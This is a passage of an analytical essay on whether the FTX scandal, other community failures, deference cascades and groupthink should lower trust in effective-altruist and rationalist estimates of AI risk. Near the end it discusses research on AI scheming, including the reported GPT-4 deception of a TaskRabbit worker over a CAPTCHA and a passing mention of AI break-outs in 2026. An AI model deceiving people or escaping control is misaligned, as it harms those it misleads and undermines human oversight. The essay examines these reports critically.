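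The crime shows a good deal about one man and something about the temptations of one style of reasoning, but much less about the tens of thousands of people in these circles who never stole anything. The better evidence of their judgement, and especially their leaders' judgement, is how they treated him before he was caught.

### The warnings

The fullest account is TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* (2023), based on interviews with seven people and on documents from the time. Bankman-Fried founded Alameda in 2017 with Tara Mac Aulay, who had been chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism, and they planned to give half the profits to the movement's causes. The first backers and nearly all the early staff were effective altruists. One backer invested $6 million, and Jaan Tallinn lent cryptocurrency worth $110 million.

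Within months, in April 2018, four of the managers called Bankman-Fried into a conference room, offered to buy him out and threatened to leave if he stayed. They had prepared a document accusing him of "gross negligence", of misreporting numbers and of lying for his own gain. He refused to go. The four resigned, and about half of the firm's 30 employees left too.

According to four people who know of the conversations, Mac Aulay and others warned three senior figures around this time: MacAskill, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, and Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who later ran the FTX Future Fund. Mac Aulay and the others reportedly said that Bankman-Fried was dishonest, had taken control of the whole company after promising not to, and had inappropriate relationships with subordinates. TIME also saw emails in which someone wrote that they had raised doubts about his trustworthiness with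 MacAskill, who had dismissed them as "rumor". Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* describes a discussion at the Centre for Effective Altruism about his conduct while he was on its board, which he left in 2019.

The movement's leaders later embraced Bankman-Fried anyway. In less than nine months of 2022 the Future Fund gave more than $160 million to effective-altruist causes, about $33 million of it to organisations connected to MacAskill. That spring, while Elon Musk was buying Twitter, MacAskill offered to introduce him to Bankman-Fried as a possible partner. When Musk asked whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried, MacAskill replied "Very much so!" in a text message that became public through a lawsuit.

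These pieces of evidence differ in strength. The planning document, the emails and the texts are written records. Accounts of what Mac Aulay and others said to the three men come mostly from people who wouldn't give their names. One who did, the former Alameda engineer Naia Bouscal, was a close friend of Mac Aulay's and heard only one end of the phone call she described. MacAskill has said that he learned of the dispute only afterwards, and that the complaints he heard were about bad management and too much appetite for risk. *We need an independent investigation* (2024), a post on the movement's online forum, lists this and other points where leaders' accounts conflict with the press's, and says that nobody has resolved them.

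In *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article*, another staff member who quit in 2018 disputes part of the story. The writer calls Bankman-Fried a bad chief executive who never prepared for a meeting and played video games while people talked to him. But he had let the writer tell job candidates not to join, and had paid out the writer's shares in cash although neither had signed anything. The writer had left their own company to join Alameda and blamed him for its troubles, so they had no obvious reason to be kind. Still, they agree that the accounts were a mess and that this was a clue to how FTX would keep its books.

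People who had heard these complaints had no reason to predict a theft. FTX didn't exist in April 2018, prosecutors date the start of the fraud to 2019, and none of those who gave warnings say they foresaw anything like it. But hearing that half of Bankman-Fried's staff had left because they thought him dishonest was reason enough not to assure strangers that he was trustworthy, and seeing this took no special knowledge of finance. If TIME's account is right, the leaders failed to draw that conclusion.

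According to a New Yorker report quoted in *We need an independent investigation*, a later warning came in July 2022, when someone told a private online group of movement leaders that the authorities were investigating Bankman-Fried for a crime. A participant recalled little response beyond thanks. MacAskill has said that he doesn't remember seeing the message. Its writer called the investigation "a major PR vulnerability" for the movement, and nobody seems to have asked the more important question of whether the suspicion was true.

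The same year, the movement ran a contest with cash prizes for criticism of itself. One entry, *The Effective Altruism movement is not above conflicts of interest*, argued that 80,000 Hours had covered Bankman-Fried very favourably while he was a donor, and that readers had reason to doubt its coverage of him and of cryptocurrency. The author used a pseudonym for fear of harm to their career. A panelist highlighted the entry, but it won no prize. After the collapse, a reader commented on the post that it had not predicted fraud.

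Most contest entries win nothing, so a sound panel might well have passed this one over. The pseudonym is stronger evidence of a problem, as is the experience of a forum member who wrote a harsher comment about Bankman-Fried's business that autumn, then deleted it after other members voted it down. A commenter on *I’m less approving of the EA community now* thinks that effective altruists tolerate abstract criticism far more readily than criticism of a particular person. If so, the community was least receptive to the kind of criticism it needed to hear about Bankman-Fried, and a group like that can reach bad conclusions even when many of its members reason well.

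### The investors who missed it too

Professional investors, who had more money at stake than the movement and far more practice at reading accounts, lost $1.7 billion at FTX. The former employee who disputes TIME's version is puzzled that FTX could keep such poor books and still have audited accounts and pass major investors' checks. Readers of that post gave part of the explanation, which is that nobody had hired the auditors to examine the company's internal controls and the law didn't require it. Jason Halperin, a lawyer who took part in an inquiry into the affair, points out that three of Bankman-Fried's colleagues pleaded guilty and testified that only they and he knew of the fraud. Almost any outside group would have missed a crime known to four people. The forum post, though otherwise severe with the movement's leaders, calls it very unlikely that any of them should have anticipated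 the fraud.

Cowen's short version of the argument from scandal relies on the leaders' failure to spot the fraud, which is weak evidence that they reasoned badly. The chance that they would have missed it was perhaps 0.9 even if they had reasoned impeccably, and at most 1 if they had reasoned badly, so the likelihood ratio is no more than about 1.1.

The comparison with investors doesn't excuse everything, though. As far as anyone knows, the investors had not heard from half of Alameda's original staff, and MacAskill, Beckstead and Karnofsky allegedly had. Investors also wanted a share of a fast-growing fortune, which made hard questions unpleasant to ask. One person who had worked closely with MacAskill told TIME that nobody would have given Bankman-Fried another chance if he hadn't been so rich. If the movement's leaders were no worse than venture capitalists in this respect, that is some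 comfort, but people usually defer to the communities about AI because they think them better than most at following unwelcome evidence.

Weak institutions explain part of the failure. A commenter on the forum post who knew some of those involved estimated that a proper investigation of FTX would have cost $60,000 or more, and that no organisation thought it was its job. Open Philanthropy considered it somebody else's responsibility, and the Centre for Effective Altruism was taking FTX's money. Semafor's reporter acknowledged that the Centre's leaders may not have had the expertise to know how much the red flags mattered, and noted that Bankman-Fried was on magazine covers almost until FTX collapsed. This explains why nobody investigated, but it explains less well why the endorsements were so enthusiastic, since people who know that nobody has investigated a man can say less about him.

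On November 10, 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, Beckstead and his team at the FTX Future Fund resigned, saying they feared deception or dishonesty at the company (Reynolds 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). Their letter, *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues), which MacAskill also signed, expressed regret to people who had been promised grants. Nearly anyone in their place would have resigned by then, so although the letter is good evidence that they hadn't wanted to be part of a fraud, it shows almost nothing about how they had judged Bankman-Fried beforehand.

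### Two inquiries and the Effective Ventures boards

Effective Ventures, a pair of British and American charities, housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours and about ten other projects in 2022. After FTX collapsed, it hired the law firm Mintz, whose lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents. They found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known of the fraud, according to *EV updates* (Robinson, 2023). The two charities paid the FTX bankruptcy estate $26.8 million, everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

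Effective Ventures didn't publish the lawyers' report, saying that doing so would expose confidences and give up legal privilege. Critics suspect that the law firm looked only into who knew of the crime. Whether or not they are right, the published finding clears people's character but not their judgement. It may even make the argument from scandal a little stronger. If the leaders had known about the theft, their praise of Bankman-Fried would have been a lie, which would show nothing about how they weigh evidence. They apparently didn't know, so their praise was mistaken but presumably sincere.

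The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, opened its own inquiry into the British charity in December 2022. Its report, *Charity Inquiry* (2024), found that the trustees had acted diligently and quickly once FTX fell, but it was more critical of the earlier arrangements. Two trustees had connections with FTX, one as chief executive of its foundation and the other as an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund, so people couldn't always tell on whose behalf they were acting. The charity gave no training on conflicts of interest and didn't require new trustees to disclose them until October 2022. It had financial rules that it didn't follow, and it had no finance team until 2022. Even so, the Commission found no sign that any trustee had acted against the charity's interests.

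Zachary Robinson took over the American charity in January 2023, and his *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* (2024) describes much the same problems from the inside. Neither charity had a chief executive, and volunteer boards made the decisions for around a dozen projects. In the middle of 2022 the whole group had one lawyer, who had just started. The boards had begun to discuss reforms but hadn't carried out many. I would expect most small charities whose income grew by tens of millions of dollars in a few years to have similar problems, whatever their members believed about probability. The Commission evidently thought the lessons general enough to address them to other charities.

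The way the boards choose trustees does bear on reasoning. Robinson says they now give more weight to operational experience, and less to fields like philosophy and to familiarity with effective altruism. Trustees who have read the same books and admire the same people are less likely to ask why two of them also have roles at one of the charity's funders.

Rebecca Kagan resigned from the board in 2023, later explaining that some leaders had ignored warning signs about Bankman-Fried, promoted him as a good person, and shown no interest in reform or investigation after the fraud came out. The commenter who estimated the cost of an investigation guessed that most of her colleagues had left from exhaustion and didn't share her criticisms. Members have asked more than once for a public review of what went wrong, for instance in *To what extent and how did EA indirectly contribute*, a forum post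 about the movement's part in the crime. Effective Ventures said in 2024 that it planned no further investigations.

Much of this silence had legal causes. On its lawyers' advice, Effective Ventures restricted what staff and board members could say in public, and an official inquiry was open until 2024. Most organisations facing bankruptcy claims would also have said little during those months. It's harder to explain why the silence continued afterwards in a movement that asks its members to look for their own mistakes and publish them. Without a review, members can't tell which of the leaders' decisions were reasonable, so they can't learn much from them.

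### OpenAI's directors

The FTX affair suggests that the movement's leaders trusted an impressive founder too much. A year later, by contrast, directors connected with the communities helped remove a chief executive they distrusted. On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor. Altman returned five days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had voted against him left the board.

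Two of the four directors who removed Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive had ties to effective altruism. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley had been a trustee of Effective Ventures in Britain. The other two were OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the technology executive Adam D'Angelo, so people from these communities didn't make the decision alone.

OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the board's removal of Altman, which many saw as a revolt by directors worried about AI. According to the company's March 2024 summary of the review, trust between the board and Altman had broken down for reasons other than concerns about the safety of the company's products. The lawyers thought that the board had been entitled to remove him but that his conduct hadn't required it. They also found that the directors hadn't expected to destabilise the company.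 Toner has since said that Altman withheld information from the board and gave it inaccurate accounts, which he and the company's later leadership dispute.

The directors plainly made a bad forecast. They had told almost nobody in advance, and gave staff and investors so little explanation that Altman's supporters supplied their own. A few people deliberating in secret are likely to overlook what others will do, and the directors seem to have assumed that a power they held on paper would work in practice. A reader might well see some likeness between this fault of reasoning and Rao's complaint about abstract argument with too little observation. But directors of every background misjudge how staff will react to a dismissal, and few see a rival company offer to hire their whole workforce within days.

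The OpenAI directors' failure to remove Altman permanently doesn't show that they had misjudged him. They may have been right about his candour and wrong only about who would win the power struggle. They didn't share whatever fault led MacAskill to vouch for Bankman-Fried, since they acted on their doubts about the most celebrated founder in their field.

### Complaints of abuse

In February 2023 TIME published the accounts of seven women who said that men in effective-altruist circles had harassed, coerced or assaulted them. In March Ellen Huet of Bloomberg reported similar complaints from rationalists around San Francisco, along with accounts of breakdowns among people preoccupied with the danger of AI. Most of these remain allegations, and several were made by unnamed women against unnamed men.

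One better-established incident involved a trustee of Effective Ventures' British charity and took place before he joined the board. He acknowledged it, apologised and resigned. The Charity Commission reports that the other trustees investigated and found no wider problem of the same kind within the charity, though they thought it needed clearer ways of handling complaints. That finding covers only one charity, so it doesn't contradict the women who described a wider culture in the movement. The movement's handling of the complaint looks worse. The Centre for Effective Altruism staff member who dealt with such matters said she had known about the incident since 2021, but the trustees told the Commission only in February 2023, after TIME's article. According to Robinson, Effective Ventures has since added more people to whom staff can complain and made anonymous reporting easier.

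The rationalists had already failed in a similar way. In 2018 the Center for Applied Rationality, a Berkeley organisation that teaches people to reason better, admitted that it had mishandled complaints about a man in the community. A panel of its former students had earlier reported largely in his favour.

We can learn almost nothing about how the communities reason from the fact that abuse occurred, since any movement of this size will contain some. A much higher rate here might mean something, but nobody has measured it. How officials handled the complaints is more informative, because they had to weigh testimony to decide whom to believe. In both cases people who knew and respected the man had to judge an accusation against him, and they seem to have given him too much benefit of the doubt. The same thing seems to have happened in 2018, when, according to Bouscal, MacAskill treated the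 complaints about Bankman-Fried as one person's word against another's, although most of the early managers had left over them. Other institutions protect their own in the same way, and on this evidence a group that teaches people to correct for this bias did no better.

### Leverage Research and the Zizians

Some groups around the rationalist community have come to control much of their members' lives. These cases are the most closely connected to thinking about AI, because members were often there partly to save the world from AI or some other catastrophe.

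Geoff Anders founded Leverage Research in 2011 to study psychology and develop plans to improve the world. It organised some of the first large gatherings of effective altruists. Its staff worked on each other's minds in long sessions, and many of them lived together. In 2021 a former member, Zoe Curzi, published an essay saying that her time there had left her with lasting psychological harm, and that people in the group had come to fear harmful mental "objects" that could pass from one person to another. By then Leverage had dissolved in its original form. It later held its own inquiry, which acknowledged that some former members had very bad experiences. Curzi's account is one person's, though others have supported parts of it.

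The Zizians, a handful of people around a blogger called Ziz LaSota, are a far worse case. LaSota moved to the San Francisco area hoping to help with AI safety, then turned against the organisations working on it. LaSota took an idea from the rationalists' work on decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, that someone known never to give in to threats will face fewer of them. LaSota's followers seem to have made this a reason to meet any pressure with force. Investigators have linked the group to six deaths, including those of members. In 2025 prosecutors charged people associated with it over the killings of a landlord in California and a Border Patrol agent in Vermont. Charges aren't convictions, and it is unclear how far the killings followed from the doctrine rather than from a dispute over rent and a traffic stop that went wrong.

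For a 2025 essay on why such groups keep forming among rationalists, the rationalist writer Ozy Brennan interviewed people from several of the perhaps half a dozen Brennan counts. Part of Brennan's explanation is that Yudkowsky's early essays seem to promise readers that they can learn to think far better than other people and so help to decide humanity's future. Most find that this doesn't happen, and some look for a teacher who can make it happen. They also take strange ideas seriously enough to act on them, while an ordinary person would not act on an ordinary-sounding argument for something terrible. The groups that went wrong tended to be isolated and to spend their time on members' psychology, where nothing outside the group could show them that they were mistaken.

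This is the clearest fault of reasoning in any of the cases, and people could plausibly make it about AI too, where there is also little outside the argument to check it against. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because these groups had only a few dozen members, who took the idea that AI was dangerous from the wider community and then built on it. Their behaviour may show what fear of a catastrophe can do to isolated people, whether or not the fear is justified. People who correctly believed that a plague was coming might also have fallen in with bad leaders. The groups count against the AI estimates only if the wider community reached those estimates using the same habit that led the members astray.

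The wider community didn't follow them either. The Center for Applied Rationality excluded LaSota after a protest in 2019, and other rationalists published warnings about the group well before the killings of 2025. They acted on the evidence against LaSota faster than the leaders of effective altruism acted on the evidence against Bankman-Fried, perhaps because LaSota wasn't funding them.

### Ranking the cases

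The cases can be ranked by how much more probable each event was in a group with the relevant fault than in one without it. The ratios below are guesses. Someone who believes all of TIME's sources would raise the first ratio, and someone who believes MacAskill's account would bring it close to 1.

| Event | Fault that would explain it | Probability with the fault | Probability without it | Likelihood ratio |
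|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders vouched for Bankman-Fried after warnings | Trusting a rich ally too readily | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 |
| Several high-control groups formed | Acting on long arguments without outside checks | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| OpenAI's directors misjudged the reaction to Altman's dismissal | Overconfidence in a closed discussion | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Officials mishandled complaints of abuse | Favouring respected colleagues | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
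| Effective Ventures' boards supervised too little | Choosing trustees who think alike | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Movement leaders failed to foresee the fraud | Poor judgement in general | 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

I put the warnings first because they concern several of the movement's most senior people, who had some evidence and had years to reconsider. The high-control groups show a more alarming way of thinking, but in far fewer people. I am least sure of the ratio for these groups, because nobody knows how many a community of that size and age would normally produce.

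Multiplying the six ratios together, which would give about 34, would be a mistake because they are evidence for different faults and some describe the same few people. MacAskill and Beckstead allegedly received the warnings, signed the resignation letter and sat on the Effective Ventures board, so a single misjudgement of one donor accounts for much of the list. The list also contains only failures, since journalists don't write exposés about donors whom charities quietly turned away. It leaves out the employees who walked out of Alameda in 2018, most of them effective altruists, who had judged Bankman-Fried correctly four years before the investors did.

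## Deference and groupthink

In two of the failures around Bankman-Fried, people took someone's word or kept quiet. MacAskill and others repeated a flattering story about his modest life without checking it, and a forum member deleted a harsh comment about his business after other members voted it down. If similar habits shaped the communities' AI risk estimates, many members could hold the same view although few had judged the matter themselves, and an outsider who relied on the number of people who agreed would be badly misled.

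### Taking someone's word and keeping quiet

Deference means adopting a view because a trusted person or group holds it, as a patient sensibly does when she takes a cardiologist's advice about a heart valve. In the discussion under Sam Clarke's *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022), one member of the effective-altruist forum explains that people there use the word for changing your mind because of what another person believes, without going through the reasons. Being persuaded by an argument doesn't count. Another member doubts that people can keep the two apart. When a clever friend predicts when AI will match humans and gives technical reasons, the listener may believe the date because she trusts the friend, and later remember the reasons as what convinced her.

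Groupthink is a cohesive group's tendency to suppress doubt in order to preserve agreement. The psychologist Irving Janis made the term famous in 1972 with a study of foreign-policy disasters, including the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. Arthur Schlesinger, a historian advising President Kennedy, had told Kennedy in writing that the plan was a mistake, but he said almost nothing against it in the meetings and later reproached himself for that.

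An outsider can usually detect deference by asking, because people who defer have no reason to hide it. Groupthink is harder to detect because people with doubts won't mention them. Heavy deference may also keep people quiet, because a newcomer with a doubt is likely to assume that the experts dealt with it years ago.

### What copying costs

Suppose ten people study AI separately and each concludes that it is dangerous. Suppose also that each was twice as likely to reach that conclusion if AI is dangerous as if it isn't. Each judgement then has a likelihood ratio of 2, and because the judgements are independent, the ratios multiply to 2 to the power of 10, or 1,024. Someone who began with a credence of 0.01 should end at about 0.91. If nine of the ten copied the first, their judgements add no evidence, so the combined ratio is still 2 and the credence should rise only to about 0.02. The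 copying is not evidence that the conclusion is false.

Copying can be rational for each person and still leave the group badly informed. In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described how this happens and named the result, in which later people copy earlier ones, an information cascade. In a simple version, players know that an urn holds either two red balls and one blue or two blue and one red. Each in turn draws a ball in private, puts it back and announces which urn she thinks it is, going by her own ball if she is undecided. If the first two players say "red", the third should say "red" even if she drew blue, because two draws outweigh one. The same goes for everybody after her, so later announcements add no information. Such a run settles on the wrong urn one time in five, however many people play, whereas a hundred players who showed one another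 their balls would be wrong less than once in a thousand games. When Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt played a similar game with students in the 1990s, cascades formed in about three quarters of the rounds where they could have.

AI risk estimates are probabilities, so they convey more information than a choice between two options, but people can double-count the evidence behind them. Suppose five people start at even odds, and each has independent private evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 in favor of the same conclusion. They announce their odds in turn, each combining her own evidence with all the earlier announcements as if those were independent of one another. The fifth person announces odds of 65,536 to 1, although the combined evidence supports only 32 to 1.

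| Speaker | Odds from her own evidence | Odds she announces | Odds that all the evidence so far supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2:1 | 2:1 | 2:1 |
| Second | 2:1 | 4:1 | 4:1 |
| Third | 2:1 | 16:1 | 8:1 |
| Fourth | 2:1 | 256:1 | 16:1 |
| Fifth | 2:1 | 65,536:1 | 32:1 |

Suppose five people start at even odds on a claim, each has independent 2:1 evidence for it, and they announce their odds in turn. If each treats every earlier announcement as independent evidence, the fifth announces odds about 2,000 times what the evidence warrants, although nobody has lied. Real people aren't this naive, but the error grows in the same direction whenever listeners forget that the speakers have influenced one another. If all five had announced only the 2:1 that their own evidence supported, anyone could have multiplied the figures and got the correct odds of 32:1.

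### Where members get their views about AI

Clarke suspected that few of the people who give AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will match or surpass human abilities, have worked out their own. In Clarke's view, members may therefore treat one another's dates as independent evidence when all of them come from perhaps ten people.

A member who replied had tried to trace one such belief. In 2018, more than a dozen people told this member that AI would soon pass a certain threshold. When pressed, they said that smart people they trusted thought so. The member spoke to a couple of those people, who had also picked it up from people they thought smart, and eventually traced the belief to one person, Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. But a cascade can spread a true belief as easily as a false one, and Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later.

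In October 2022, 91 users of the effective-altruist forum and LessWrong answered a survey that Clarke helped to run. They ranked the three people they deferred to most about AI timelines. The two most common answers, each given at least twice as often as any other, were "myself", meaning the respondent's own impression, and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Cotra had written a long report that estimated when human-level AI would arrive by comparing the computing power it might need with what brains and evolution have used. Next came Yudkowsky, Karnofsky, and the AI researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Paul Christiano. The organisers treated Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano as one cluster because their views rest on similar assumptions.

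The survey's respondents were volunteers, "myself" is the flattering answer, and the questions were about dates rather than the probability of catastrophe. The survey still suggests that many members have worked some things out for themselves and that many rely on about half a dozen people, several of whom think alike. Newcomers probably rely on others most. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* warns that people can leave an introduction to the subject confused and still believe its conclusions. The number of independent judgements in these communities is probably well above one but far below the number of members.

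### Yudkowsky's record

When many people take their views from a few, the track records of those few matter. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, examined the record of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the most famous of them. Yudkowsky had by then begun to say that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel thought this had frightened many people in the community more than the arguments justified, partly through what he called deference cascades. He argued that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of anyone else who is clever and has thought about the subject for a long time.

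Garfinkel's evidence is a series of Yudkowsky's forecasts. In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology, the engineering of matter atom by atom, no later than 2010, and thought it would wipe out humanity by default. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers in a basement using some deep insights and little computing power to write a program that could improve itself and soon take over the world. Hanson thought he underrated computing power and data, and AI has since advanced by using enormous quantities of both. By the early 2010s Yudkowsky put the chance of doom at around 50%, based on arguments that Garfinkel thinks still had large gaps. One was the assumption of a very sudden leap in AI's abilities, which many researchers have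 since come to doubt.

Garfinkel acknowledges that he selected failures and that a full review would make Yudkowsky look better. The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo objected in the comments that this method penalizes the wrong people. He argued that anyone who says something new about a hard subject will have a mixed record, and that people with clean records have mostly made no large claims. Rewarding them would leave everyone deferring to people who are themselves deferring. Ngo would adjust Yudkowsky's estimates for overconfidence but still give them weight. If Yudkowsky is 90% sure of his main claims and other researchers are 10% sure, halving his figure and giving it 30% of the weight yields 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.1, or about 0.2, twice the estimate of someone who ignored him.

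Garfinkel replied that an original thinker may still be badly calibrated. He argued that members had already agreed to take AI risk seriously and now needed to know whether the risk was 5% or 99%. He later conceded that he should have either dropped his overall claim about how much to defer to Yudkowsky or defended it more explicitly.

Ngo also said that effective altruists had moved strongly towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade, and that this outweighed anything on Garfinkel's list. Whether it does depends on why they moved. Their change of mind is good evidence for his views if they weighed the arguments or watched AI improve faster than they had expected, but very weak evidence if they followed people they admired, as the survey suggests some of them did.

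Garfinkel's evidence concerns the technology forecasts of Yudkowsky, who did the most to spread worry about AI risk. Readers who adopted his near-certain estimate would have reason to lower it even if Bankman-Fried had never committed fraud.

### The spread of estimates

Members' estimates differ too much for them to have simply copied Yudkowsky's number. Garfinkel put the probability of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage. Ord, in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, put it at one in ten over the next hundred years. People who read the same essays and go to the same conferences give odds that differ by a factor of nearly 1,900, from 1 to 19 (5%) to 99 to 1 (99%).

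People in these communities who disagree about the size of the risk could still have copied from one another the question itself and the belief that the answer is far above zero. Garfinkel calls his own figure "extremely high". People can argue for years over whether a probability is 5% or 95% while hardly any of them consider 0.1%. The spread of estimates is therefore strong evidence against a cascade about the size of the risk, but much weaker evidence against a cascade about whether the risk is serious. Better evidence against the second kind of cascade is that some people with no ties to the communities are worried too.

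Members also have a norm against double-counting. They distinguish an independent impression, based only on the arguments and evidence, from an all-things-considered view, which also takes other people's beliefs into account. In *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of expert interviews, the interviewer asked people to answer from their own model of the world and avoid deferring. The table above shows why this is a good rule, but it's hard to follow. One member who discussed Clarke's post found that the two kinds of view blend over time. Clarke had written the post because people kept reporting dates without saying which kind of view they were giving.

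Some members have already allowed for the communities' faults in their estimates. An employee of 80,000 Hours who put the risk at around 5% this century thought that estimates like that one probably already reflected worries about groupthink and selectively chosen arguments. An outsider who lowers such an estimate for the same reasons would be correcting it twice.

### Reasons to keep quiet

In January 2023 about ten effective altruists, most of whom worked on existential risk, posted a critique of the movement that ran to more than 20,000 words. They stayed anonymous because they feared for their careers and funding. They wrote that members are very alike, and described the typical one as a white man in his twenties or thirties who studied philosophy, maths, computing or economics at an elite university. Organisations hire and fund people for "value-alignment". The term ought to mean wanting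 to do the most good, but the critics say that in practice it means accepting a package of views that includes longtermism, utilitarianism and the movement's usual approach to existential risk.

They argue that funding pressures researchers to accept the package. A few funders who know one another pay for most of the work, so a researcher who offends one may lose the support of all of them. If a funder could read an important idea as an attack on the movement's foundations, the sensible choice is to drop it. The movement therefore gets plenty of shallow criticism, which corrects details in the movement's own language, but very little deep criticism, which challenges its basic assumptions or prominent people.

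The critics were insiders, and the funding pattern they describe is on the public record. The rest is testimony from people whose experience nobody can check. They say that each of them reached most of the criticisms separately before they compared notes, which would make their agreement stronger evidence, but readers have to trust them on that too. They also overstate the research when they call diversity one of the main predictors of how well groups think. A 2007 meta-analysis of work teams by Sujin and Irwin Horwitz found that differences in expertise improved results somewhat, while differences in traits such as age, sex and race had no reliable effect. So the members' similar education is probably a bigger concern for their AI estimates than their similar demographics.

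Hiring for value-alignment can also produce agreement even when nobody copies others or stays silent. Suppose that 1,000 students hear the argument for AI risk, and the 50 who find it convincing join the group. All the members then agree, though each judged independently, and they don't hear from the 950 who were unconvinced. Garfinkel suggests deferring to the average view of clever people who have studied the subject, but warns that this pool may lean towards high estimates because of who enters it. This kind of selection pushes the group's estimate up, whereas copying alone could move it in either direction.

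In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) examine web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions, and describe how people enter the field. In their example, a computer science student joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, takes a job at a company that builds language models, and spends her spare time on papers posted to the same forums that recruited her. They conclude that the overlapping groups have merged into one "epistemic community" with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, in which recruitment and research reinforce each other. Much of this would also fit a medical student who joins a society, reads the set books and finds a job through people she met there. Ahmed and colleagues studied only this community, so their work shows that the channels for a cascade exist but can't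 show that members copy each other more than people in other fields do.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separate AI safety is from AI ethics, whose researchers study present harms such as biased decisions and often regard talk of extinction as a distraction. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of co-author links joined people in the same camp. Of the pairs made up of one safety author and one ethics author, 16.9% could reach each other within five links, against 21.5% when the researchers shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random.

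The gap is real but less dramatic than the 83.1% suggests. By the keyword measure, 51% of the authors in the network had done work that touched both subjects, and any two specialties would show some separation. Roytburg and Miller also acknowledge that writing papers together is different from reading each other's papers. Their safety authors are not the same group as the effective-altruist and rationalist communities. A conference paper on making image classifiers robust may count as safety work even if its authors have never heard of LessWrong, while forum posts, where much of the communities' thinking appears, don't count at all. The study supports, at most, the conclusion that people who worry about AI catastrophe seldom work with the researchers best placed to tell them they are wrong.

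Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* gives some reasons why AI safety researchers may be prone to groupthink. When David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual venues, one answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. The article also says that researchers often live with and date one another. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, the field's largest donor, so at least one publication has criticised the field while taking that donor's money.

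### Groupthink in research on scheming

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, make the most specific charge about AI itself. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and reviewed studies of scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its makers didn't intend. They say that a small set of overlapping authors wrote most of these studies, and that all belong to a tight-knit community that expects very powerful AI soon, which creates a constant risk of "groupthink". They compare the field to research in the 1960s and 1970s that seemed to show apes learning language. That ended when Herb Terrace, an early enthusiast, recorded his sessions with a chimpanzee named Nim and saw that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs.

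Their best example is closer to an information cascade than to groupthink. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had deceived a TaskRabbit worker into solving a CAPTCHA. Newspapers and researchers repeated the story, often without mentioning that a human researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and done the browsing. Each retelling looked like further support, but all rested on a single anecdote.

Summerfield and colleagues infer the risk of groupthink from who the researchers are and from weak methods, such as missing control conditions. They don't report anyone suppressing a doubt, and people can use weak methods without any pressure to conform. They also say that scheming may be a serious danger, and the break-outs of 2026 have since added evidence that didn't depend on an experimenter's script. But a field whose members share assumptions especially needs outsiders to check its results, and the little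 evidence on whether this happens is discouraging. In a pilot for a larger study, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) found that none of ten alignment papers cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central result. With such a small sample, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as about 28%. Nine of the ten discussed their own limitations at some length, which people trying to protect a consensus would be unlikely to do.

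### Paying for criticism

The communities' strongest reply to the charge of groupthink is that they pay people to disagree with them. The 2022 criticism contest drew 341 entries and gave $120,000 to 31 of them. Jennifer Lin won $20,000, one of the largest prizes, for a critical review of the timelines report by Cotra, the person whom surveyed members named most often apart from themselves. Lin doubted that 2022 AI designs would scale up to human-level ability. She also argued against the report's outer limit on the date, because nobody knows how to define a set of possible designs that is small enough to search but sure to include a successful one. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave $225,000 to essays on AI risk, and most of the winners argued that the danger was smaller or further off than many members believed.

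Before the results of the 2022 contest came out, Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest* that the movement wanted criticism of its tactics, and to some extent its strategy, "but only within the framework". The failure of the entry on crypto money fits that objection, as does the experience of Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who wrote a critique of existential risk research in 2021. They reported that some colleagues had tried to stop its publication, and that senior scholars had privately told them that people who criticised the movement's central figures could lose their funding.

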